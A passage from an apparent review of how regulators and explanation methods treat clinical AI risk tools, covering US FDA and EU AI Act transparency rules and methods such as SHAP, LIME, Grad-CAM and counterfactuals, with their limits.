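The FDA has changed its interpretation of the statute, although the statute itself has not changed since 2016. Its previous guidance, issued in September 2022, treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which put even calculators for slowly developing risks outside the exemption. Software that produces a single score can still fail the criterion on recommendations. Under the 2026 policy, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software remains a device in law, and the agency could begin enforcing the requirements without any action by Congress.

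The FDA now considers urgency only under the criterion on independent review. In 2022 it also counted time-critical decisions against software under the criterion on recommendations. The guidance issued on 6 January 2026 still referred to the old position, so the FDA reissued it on 29 January to remove the reference.

Industry critics argued that the 2022 guidance added conditions that Congress had not written. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw it. The policy on single outputs addresses part of that complaint, but the rule on urgency remains, and none of the four statutory criteria mentions time. The FDA can reply that software does not enable a review if users have no time for one. That is a reasonable reading of "enabling", but a model's prediction horizon is a poor guide to how long users have to check its output. A doctor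 in a ten-minute appointment may have less time to examine a ten-year risk estimate than a ward team has to examine a 24-hour one.

An opposite objection is that the exemption relies on busy professionals to judge the data and validation behind a model, a task that regulators give to specialist reviewers. The FDA suggests that developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can do this review, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations on what the tests should involve.

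### US transparency rules for devices and record systems

When software counts as a medical device, the FDA mainly looks for evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. In 2024 the agency, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe the model and its data, performance and limitations, and suggests a model card, a short standard summary, as one way to do so. These documents encourage explanation where it helps the user, but they do not make it a general condition of approval.

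A separate 2024 federal rule on health records, HTI-1, requires developers of certified electronic record systems to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply as part of the system. The attributes include the tool's purpose, its training data, how its developer tested it for validity and fairness, and how the developer will keep it up to date. They describe the tool in general and do not explain its estimate for an individual patient. The requirement took effect in January 2025 and applies whether or not the tool is a medical device, so it can cover a sepsis model inside a record system. In December 2025 the federal office that issued the rule proposed removing the requirement in a deregulatory package called HTI-5.

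### European Union: the duty to make outputs interpretable

The EU's AI Act applies to medical software in addition to existing device law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex I, these include products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, if an outside body must assess them before sale. They also include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the great majority of AI-enabled medical devices need an outside assessment and are therefore high-risk. A sepsis alarm would normally qualify under Annex I.

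Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what providers, usually manufacturers, must tell deployers, such as hospitals. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer may be able to interpret an output without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a hospital can interpret a predicted risk of 40% correctly if it knows which event and period the figure covers, that the figure assumes usual care, and how well the model is calibrated.

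The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) also requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

The article requires the instructions to describe a system's explanatory capabilities only "where applicable", which can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a provider must describe an explanation function only if the system has one. On a wider reading, the general duty to make outputs interpretable means that some systems must have such a function, and the instructions must then describe it. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the article requires accuracy information without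 that qualification but attaches "where applicable" both to explanatory capabilities and to the information that helps deployers interpret the output. The wider reading is still persuasive where a hospital could not use an output safely without knowing the reasons for it. A screen that said only "high risk", without naming the event or the period, would fail on either reading.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Available interpretation tools and methods are to be taken into account, but the article does not prescribe any. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these oversight measures,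 including any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the students Lyell and colleagues tested deferred to wrong alerts despite a warning. The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions as a device, while the AI Act requires design and information that help people resist it.

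### Later dates and possible exceptions

The European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, including medical devices.

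The amended Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough for a system to count as on the market, so a manufacturer that sold its first sepsis alarm in July 2028 could keep selling the same model unchanged without meeting Article 13. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, which could affect public hospitals if national law classes them as authorities.

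The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The amendment instructs the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions. A separate proposal of December 2025 would go further and, according to Taylor Wessing, make device law the primary framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament supported a similar move during the negotiations on the July amendment, but the final agreement left medical devices under the Act.

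### A right to explanation for some patients

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

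The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient whose doctors acted on a sepsis alarm cannot use it if the alarm is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, even though the decision may have been a matter of life and death. This limit follows from the structure of the Act, which treats devices as products and Annex III systems as threats to rights as well as safety.

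Emergency triage is the main clinical use on the list. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines expressly classify a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it performs no formal clinical assessment. Tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls do not count.

Many triage systems are also medical devices. Patients probably keep the Article 86 right to an explanation for these systems, though the law is less clear. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage from the drafts, which were still open for comment in June 2026, under which such a system is high-risk through Annex I if it meets the conditions for devices. A manufacturer might argue that the system therefore falls outside Annex III and Article 86. However, the recitals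 of the July amendment suggest that a system can fall under both annexes, since they provide a single assessment procedure for such systems. Article 86 also covers systems listed in Annex III regardless of which route made them high-risk.

If triage software gave a man with chest pain a low priority and he had a heart attack in the waiting room, Article 86 would require the hospital to tell him that software had influenced his place in the queue, whether a nurse had reviewed it, and which facts mainly led to the decision. Those facts might be that his pulse and blood pressure were normal and that nobody had yet recorded an electrocardiogram. The hospital would not have to give him the model's formula. He could use the explanation to challenge the decision, but it would come too late to help the nurse avoid a mistake.

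It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the right formally exists already. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part, so a hospital could argue that no system is yet legally high-risk. The exception for older systems strengthens that argument, because software on the market before December 2027 generally comes under the Act only after a significant change. A patient could reply that legislators would have listed Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it. The hospital has the stronger case on the wording, and few patients are likely to succeed with an Article 86 request before December 2027.

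### When a risk estimate is an automated decision

EU data-protection law already provides another way to obtain an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision uses health data, it generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

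In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision, because a bank drew strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and the bank had refused her a loan. The agency argued that the decision was the bank's. The ruling limited the defence most software vendors would offer, that their model only produces a score and a doctor makes the decision.

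In February 2025 the court ruled on what people in that position can learn. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that the company might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

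The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have to differ to change the model's output. For the patient in the invented model, the explanation might be that the estimate would have been 10% instead of 40% with normal lactate, and that the hospital's threshold for intensive care is 30%. The ruling also gives some legal weight to faithfulness, since it concerns principles that were "actually applied" and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not satisfy it.

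Both cases concerned credit, so applying them to hospitals is an inference. A doctor who examines the patient, considers the 40% and decides on intensive care has not made a solely automated decision. Software that reorders an emergency department queue without anyone reviewing the result probably has. It is harder to classify a triage score that nurses can override but almost never do, though a court might find that they draw strongly on it, as the bank did. Automation bias would then have legal consequences, since the more staff defer to a score, the closer it comes to being an automated decision. A hospital could defend itself by showing how often staff depart from the score and why.

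The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

### Britain: guidance and experiments

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose and require manufacturers to show that devices are safe and perform as intended, but they do not specifically require an explanation of a model's output. The MHRA has addressed explainability mainly through guidance and pilot projects.

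In 2022 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) included Project Glass Box in its reform programme for software and AI. The agency treated interpretability as a question of safety and effectiveness, reasoning that a device's performance depends on the people who use it as well as on the model. The transparency principles it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024 take the same approach. For a hospital buying a sepsis alarm, the practical question is then whether staff make better decisions with it, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps them do so.

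The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which manufacturers, the regulator and the health service use real products to work through difficult questions. Its pilot ran from 2024 to 2025 and covered explainability, among other problems. One of the products was Lenus Stratify, which estimates risks for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so clinicians have more time to consider its results than they would with a cardiac arrest alarm. A regulator can learn from a sandbox what evidence manufacturers can produce, but the findings are not binding. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.

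British data-protection law gives patients a more definite entitlement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22, treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. It is doubtful that a nurse who approves every triage score without looking at the patient would count as meaningfully involved. When a significant decision is solely automated, organisations must give people information about it, let them contest the result and provide human intervention. The Act keeps stricter limits on such decisions when they use health data. SCHUFA and the Austrian case do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account.

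### The product, the model or the individual output

The rules differ most in whether they demand an account of the product, of the model's calculation or of the output for one patient.

| Rule | Who receives the account | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for CDS | Clinician | Mainly the product, plus the patient's data and, in some cases, the variables that influenced the recommendation |
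| US device regulation | Regulator and users | The product, with the model's logic encouraged where available |
| US rule on record systems (HTI-1) | Users of the record system | The product |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospital and its staff | The product and how to interpret its outputs, with explanations of outputs "where applicable" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Patient | The individual decision and the system's role in it |
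| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Patient | The individual output, if it amounts to an automated decision |
| British device regulation | Regulator and users | The product |
| British data-protection law | Patient | The individual decision, if no human was meaningfully involved |

None of these rules gives clinicians or patients a general right to see the model's full calculation. Patients have the strongest rights to an explanation of an individual result, but usually only after a decision has been made. A doctor who sees a 40% risk estimate from a sepsis alarm is entitled to information about the product, such as its purpose, its limits and how it performed in tests. The manufacturer still mostly decides whether the screen also gives reasons for that patient's estimate.

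## Generic methods that explain any model after the fact

A manufacturer that wants to show reasons beside a risk estimate can usually do so without changing the model. Generic explanation methods compute the reasons afterwards, need no clinical knowledge and work for many tasks. They include SHAP, LIME and heat maps for medical images.

### The case for generic methods

The main advantage of generic methods is that developers can keep their most accurate model. Class activation mapping, an early heat-map technique, worked only on image-recognition networks of one design, so developers had to rebuild and retrain any other network before they could explain it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared the two versions of one network on a standard set of photographs and found that the original misclassified 30.4% and the rebuilt version 33.4%. Their method, Grad-CAM,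 explains the original network, so it does not reduce its accuracy.

LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run the model and see its output. A hospital could therefore use them on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, or compare two competing products with the same tool. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, points out that such a method will also work on models not yet invented.

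"Why Should I Trust You?" also argues that explanations can reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. In one example, a model classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism and was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. The test posts had the same pattern, so the model scored well despite the fault. The paper also mentions a medical dataset with a similar problem, in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

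### Shapley attribution and SHAP

A Shapley attribution divides the difference between a patient's output and a reference output among the inputs. The rule comes from game theory, where it shares a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. For a model with M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. In words, the procedure switches the inputs from their reference values to the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the output.

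The invented model has two inputs, so they can be changed in two orders. The reference patient has neither sign and has log-odds of −3. If lactate changes first, it adds 1.2 to the log-odds, and breathing then adds 1.4. If breathing changes first, it adds 0.8, and lactate then adds 1.8. Lactate's average contribution is 1.5 and breathing's is 1.1, which add up to 2.6, the full change from −3 to −0.4. The rule has split the interaction of 0.6 equally between the two findings.

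Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule and gave a mathematical argument for it. They considered every method that explains an output as a sum of one number per input, and set three conditions:

- The numbers add up to the model's output, once the reference output is included.
- An input that is missing gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

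Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its inputs, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. This theorem is a strong reason to prefer SHAP to an improvised way of dividing credit among inputs, but it applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing.

### The choice of reference patient

Suppose the reference patient already breathes fast but has normal lactate. The model gives that patient log-odds of −2.2. Switching lactate to "high" raises them by 1.8, whether lactate or breathing is switched first. Switching breathing has no effect because both patients breathe fast. The model, the patient and the 40.1% risk have not changed, but lactate now receives 1.8 and breathing, which previously received a substantial share, receives 0.

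Both explanations are correct. One compares the patient with someone who has neither sign, and the other compares her with someone who is already breathless, which may suit a ward full of people with chronic lung disease. A doctor who sees only the numbers cannot tell which comparison the software made.

SHAP normally compares the patient with the average output for a background group. If 20% of ward patients have high lactate and 25% have fast breathing, independently of each other, the average log-odds are −2.53. The patient's shares then become 1.26 for lactate and 0.87 for breathing. If a hospital replaced this background group with intensive care patients, every explanation would change, even with the same model.

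### Inputs that rise and fall together

High lactate and fast breathing often occur together in real patients, so it also matters how the procedure fills in lactate when it treats lactate as unknown. It can draw values from patients in general or only from patients who share the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the second option, but because that is hard to compute, they also allow an approximation that treats the inputs as independent.

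Suppose instead that a model uses lactate alone, with log-odds of −3 + 2L, and that 60% of patients who breathe fast have high lactate, compared with 20% of all patients. For a patient with both findings, the version that treats the findings as independent gives lactate 1.6 and breathing 0. The version that accounts for the correlation gives lactate 1.2 and breathing 0.4, because fast breathing helps to predict high lactate, even though the formula doesn't include breathing.

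The independent version avoids this, but it can run the model on impossible patients, such as one whose average blood pressure is higher than their peak. The model was not trained on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), a paper on heart tracings, cites evidence that SHAP and LIME both perform poorly on strongly correlated biomedical signals.

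An exact calculation also needs the model's output for every subset of inputs. A large model has too many subsets for that, so the software usually samples some and estimates the rest.

### LIME's local straight line

LIME approximates the model near one patient with a simple formula. It makes copies of the patient with some findings switched off at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are more like the patient. It then fits a weighted sum, usually of only a few inputs, to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

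With two findings, there are only four possible versions of the patient. If LIME gives the patient herself a weight of 1, each copy with one finding removed ½, and the copy with both removed ¼, the fitted sum assigns 1.6 to lactate and 1.2 to breathing, in log-odds. Its total for the patient is −0.47 instead of −0.4, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the interaction between the findings. If the closest copies counted for far more than the rest, the values for lactate and breathing would approach 1.8 and 1.4.

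LIME's user has to decide how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for leaving this to rules of thumb. They show that one weighting makes the fit return Shapley values, and SHAP's general version uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no simple formula that is faithful where a model changes direction sharply even among similar patients. They propose measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user that figure.

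Random sampling can also make two runs on the same patient give different reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, considers this a serious limit in high-stakes care and suggests it may partly explain why anaesthesia researchers use SHAP more often. The results can also be hard to use on free text. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes explanations of clinical notes that highlight trivial words instead of medical phrases.

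### Heat maps

Grad-CAM explains convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds many small grids, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. To explain a score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes these steps:

1. It calculates the gradient for each cell of each grid, which is how much the pneumonia score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
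2. It averages the gradients over each grid to get a single weight for that grid.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the result to the size of the image and displays it as colours.

Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 3 and 1 in those grids scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and is highlighted on the map. A cell with values of 0 and 4 scores −0.8 and stays blank, so the map leaves out evidence against pneumonia.

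The picture is also coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest radiograph 40 cm wide, each cell would be nearly 3 cm wide, much wider than a small nodule.

Gradients can explain tables of measurements too. The integrated gradients method moves the inputs in small steps from reference values to the patient's values and adds up the gradients along the way. In the invented model, with a reference patient who has neither sign, it gives 1.5 for lactate and 1.1 for breathing, the same as the Shapley rule.

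### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation program searches for a small change to the inputs that would move the output across a chosen threshold, such as 30% for intensive care. For the invented patient, normal lactate would lower the output to 10.0% and normal breathing would lower it to 14.2%, so someone has to decide which to show. If the target were 12%, only the lactate change would be enough on its own.

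*UniCoMTE* (2025) applies the idea to electrocardiograms. For each of 149 abnormal recordings, the researchers looked for changes that would make the model classify the recording as normal. They counted the features in each explanation to measure how much a reader must take in.

Counterfactuals are easy to understand and need no rule for dividing credit among inputs, but "normal lactate would give 10%" describes only the model's formula. It means that the model assigns a 10% risk to patients who breathe fast and have normal lactate, many of whom may never have had the illness that raised this patient's lactate. If she is bleeding internally, a treatment that cleared the lactate without stopping the bleeding would lower the displayed risk to 10% but leave her in as much danger as before. Conversely, a transfusion might save her while her lactate is still high. SHAP and LIME weights do not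 show what a treatment would do either.

### When methods disagree

The invented patient now has several explanations, all in log-odds and all correct.

| Method | What it compares the patient with | Lactate | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | A patient with neither sign | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Shapley | A patient who already breathes fast | 1.8 | 0 |
| Shapley | The average for the ward | 1.26 | 0.87 |
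| LIME | Altered copies, with closer ones counting more | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| One change at a time | The same patient without that finding | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Larger models leave far more room for explanation methods to disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets, none of them clinical. On a neural network that rated criminal defendants using only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the identity and rank of fewer than 10% of the most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided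 the picture into the same patches.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people who work with these methods how they choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Newer results from clinical data are mixed. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026), a study of 353,680 records, compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which scrambles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11, close to no agreement. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME ranked the same three inputs highest: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. But it compared one overall score per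 input, so the methods' explanations could still differ for individual patients.

Defenders of these methods reply that different calculations answer different questions, as the table shows, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that each test of faithfulness checks the model against one reading of what the explanation claims, and that researchers have not settled which reading is right. This is a good defence of a method whose question is stated beside its answer, but it does not justify a single method giving different answers to the same question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and loan applicant gave substantially different reasons.

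Another proposed fix, from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This loses part of the appeal of after-the-fact methods, because developers would no longer be explaining the model they would otherwise have chosen. Two methods can also agree while both are unfaithful to the model.

### A formal objection to Shapley scores

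The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley scores can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. They call an input relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of the patient's values that guarantees the output. They have constructed simple yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant input gets a larger score than a relevant one.

The milder form of the problem appears in an alarm that sounds only if lactate is high and breathing is fast. The alarm stays silent for a patient with normal lactate and fast breathing. Normal lactate alone guarantees this, so breathing is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, fast breathing still gets a Shapley value of +1/8, while lactate gets −3/8.

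A defender of Shapley scores can answer that the +1/8 is meaningful, because for someone who did not yet know the lactate result, fast breathing would double the chance of an alarm from one in four to one in two. Shapley scores measure this average influence and are not meant to identify what guarantees an output. The objection still matters in practice, because a nurse who asks why the alarm is silent wants to know what determined the result, and a bar chart does not show that breathing could not have changed it.

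### Heat maps from randomised models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a basic test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the heat maps. A map that describes what the network learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which is like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random.

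Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same picture when the network was random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result. Randomising several parts of the network scrambled the positive and negative signs but left the outline of a bird visible. Some of these pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, yet a clinician might well find them convincing.

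*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. When the researchers used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that one and passed. The original test may therefore have been too harsh on some methods, but passing it shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, which is a low standard for a clinical tool.

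### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat maps with radiologists' markings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they tested seven methods on 10 common conditions. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It did better when the model was more confident.

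*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that, on 520 findings in images from Stanford, the hottest point on Grad-CAM's heat map fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer, a newer type of network. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. Across all marked findings in images from two Vietnamese hospitals, the networks' rates were 32.7% and 22.4%, respectively. The type of finding made a large difference. At the hospital whose images the convolutional network had learned from, its heat maps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time.

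Some studies report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the map's hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases across 912 images. The overlap between the map and the marking, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.72. Most failures involved faint nodules or nodules under 3 mm. A tumour on a CT slice is a compact target, which probably helps.

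These comparisons measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. A map that misses the pneumonia may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relied on something else, such as a label in the corner of the film. A map that highlights the right region is also ambiguous, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not what that evidence was. For example, a map centred on the heart looks much the same whether the model used the heart's size or a pacemaker.

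### Tests on patient records

Measurements have no radiologist's outline to check an explanation against, so researchers remove inputs and see how the output changes. If an explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the predicted risk a lot, and removing those it ranks lowest should change it little. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large public database. It compared six explanation methods with a random ranking, using combinations of three models and three tasks (predicting death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes).

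SHAP and integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine combinations, and integrated gradients beat SHAP in seven. LIME lost to the random ranking in three, as did DeepLIFT, a faster method based on differences from a reference. The best method overall combines gradients with attention, the weights some networks give to different parts of a record, so it works only on networks that have such weights.

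Fan and colleagues advise against LIME and SHAP for these models, partly because explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. This is a problem for auditing a whole hospital but less so for explaining one patient's prediction, which would take SHAP about eight seconds. The test may also have put LIME at a disadvantage by using only 200 altered copies per patient, compared with the 5,000 Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing example. The methods that did best need access to the network's internals, which a hospital that buys a commercial product may not have.

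*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used a different test, based on short triage descriptions written to include known danger signs and alarming details meant to distract. About 50% to 52% of LIME's top-ranked words and about 48% of SHAP's fell in the sentences with the danger signs, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. Deleting one word at a time did slightly better, at 55% to 56%. All the methods picked distracting words less often than chance. The explanations therefore contained real information, but roughly half of their top words fell outside the danger-sign sentences. The test also assumes that the model relied on the danger signs when it answered correctly.

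Intensive care models are also harder to explain because their inputs change over time. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, tested 14 methods on a model that predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours and updates every five minutes from 231 measurements. In the two patients they examined in detail, the explanations from gradient, SHAP and removal methods changed markedly from one five-minute step to the next, although both patients were in circulatory failure throughout. Gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the weight to the latest readings and almost none to those from earlier hours. Some removal methods used readings taken after the prediction.

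Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn which readings to keep and penalise abrupt changes over time. The resulting explanations would be steadier and easier to use, but not necessarily faithful to the model. If the model reacts erratically to small changes, a faithful explanation should be erratic too, and smoothing it would hide a fault that staff need to know about. Two patients are also too few to show how common the problem is.

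Many developers do not check their explanations. A review of 213 cardiology studies, cited in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, found that 43% did not validate their explanations and another 37% only compared them with earlier literature. When an outcome is rare, as cardiac arrest is on a ward, developers often duplicate or discard records to balance the dataset. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* (2025) notes that few have studied how this alters the explanations.

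### Which faults matter most in an emergency

Variation between runs is a much more serious fault at the bedside than in an audit. An auditor can average explanations over thousands of patients, which cancels much of the random variation, but a nurse answering an alarm sees one explanation and has no time to run it again. Fixing the random seed would make the software repeat the same explanation, but that explanation would be just as arbitrary. Drawing more samples reduces the variation but takes longer.

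The most dangerous mistake is probably to read an explanation as advice about treatment. A team under pressure that sees "normal lactate: 10%" may treat the lactate and take longer to find the bleed. An explanation can also mislead if it doesn't state who the patient is being compared with. For example, a warning may list fast breathing as a reason because the comparison is with healthy people. A doctor who knows that this patient always breathes fast may then dismiss the warning, even though lactate alone would have justified concern.

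A change in the order of two inputs matters less. The Australian critical-care staff who dismissed such differences had some reason to, because a doctor would check both lactate and breathing anyway. It matters more when correlation between inputs leads staff to check the wrong device. Suppose a slipped sensor reports falsely low oxygen in a patient whose heart is racing. If the explanation attributes part of the oxygen reading's effect to the heart rate, the nurse may check the heart monitor first.

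The simplest calculation is often the most useful for finding a bad reading. The sepsis system TREWS determined which measurements to star by replacing one at a time, which takes only one extra run of the model per input. But somebody has to choose the replacement value. An oxygen level that would be alarming in a healthy adult can be normal for a patient with chronic lung disease, and a generic method has no medical knowledge to distinguish the two cases.

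## Explanations built for one clinical problem

A problem-specific explanation method consists of choices that developers make for one clinical task, its data and the decision that follows. For example, if an explanation is only for patients with chronic lung disease, the developer can set the replacement oxygen value at a level that is normal for them. The explanation will then stop listing their ordinary readings as reasons for alarm.

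A problem-specific method often builds on a generic one. A diabetes system described below runs SHAP and adds medical context to the result, while an insulin system changes the SHAP-like calculation itself. Problem-specific and generic methods differ in five ways.

| | Generic method | Problem-specific method |
|---|---|---|
| Units of explanation | The model's raw inputs, such as 25 measurements or the pixels of a picture | Clinical concepts, such as oxygenation or an irregular pattern of pigment |
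| Comparison group | Whatever background data the software receives, often the average patient | Patients who raise the same clinical question, such as others on the ward with suspected sepsis |
| Medical knowledge | None | Guidelines, normal ranges, or rules about the direction an effect should take |
| Decision served | Any | One, such as the next insulin dose |
| Usual test | Whether the output changes as the explanation implies | Whether specialists agree with the explanation, and sometimes whether clinicians decide better |

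The usual test of a generic method therefore measures faithfulness, while specialists' agreement measures plausibility.

### The case for fitting the explanation to the task

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023), in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, use research on how experts make decisions to argue for this approach. Experts rely on few cues; older studies found that radiologists used two to six and pathologists one to four. Irrelevant information makes their decisions worse, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Experts also group related facts into larger patterns, so they seldom reason from raw data alone. A bar chart of 25 inputs therefore gives a specialist more items than she would use and requires her to reorganise them.

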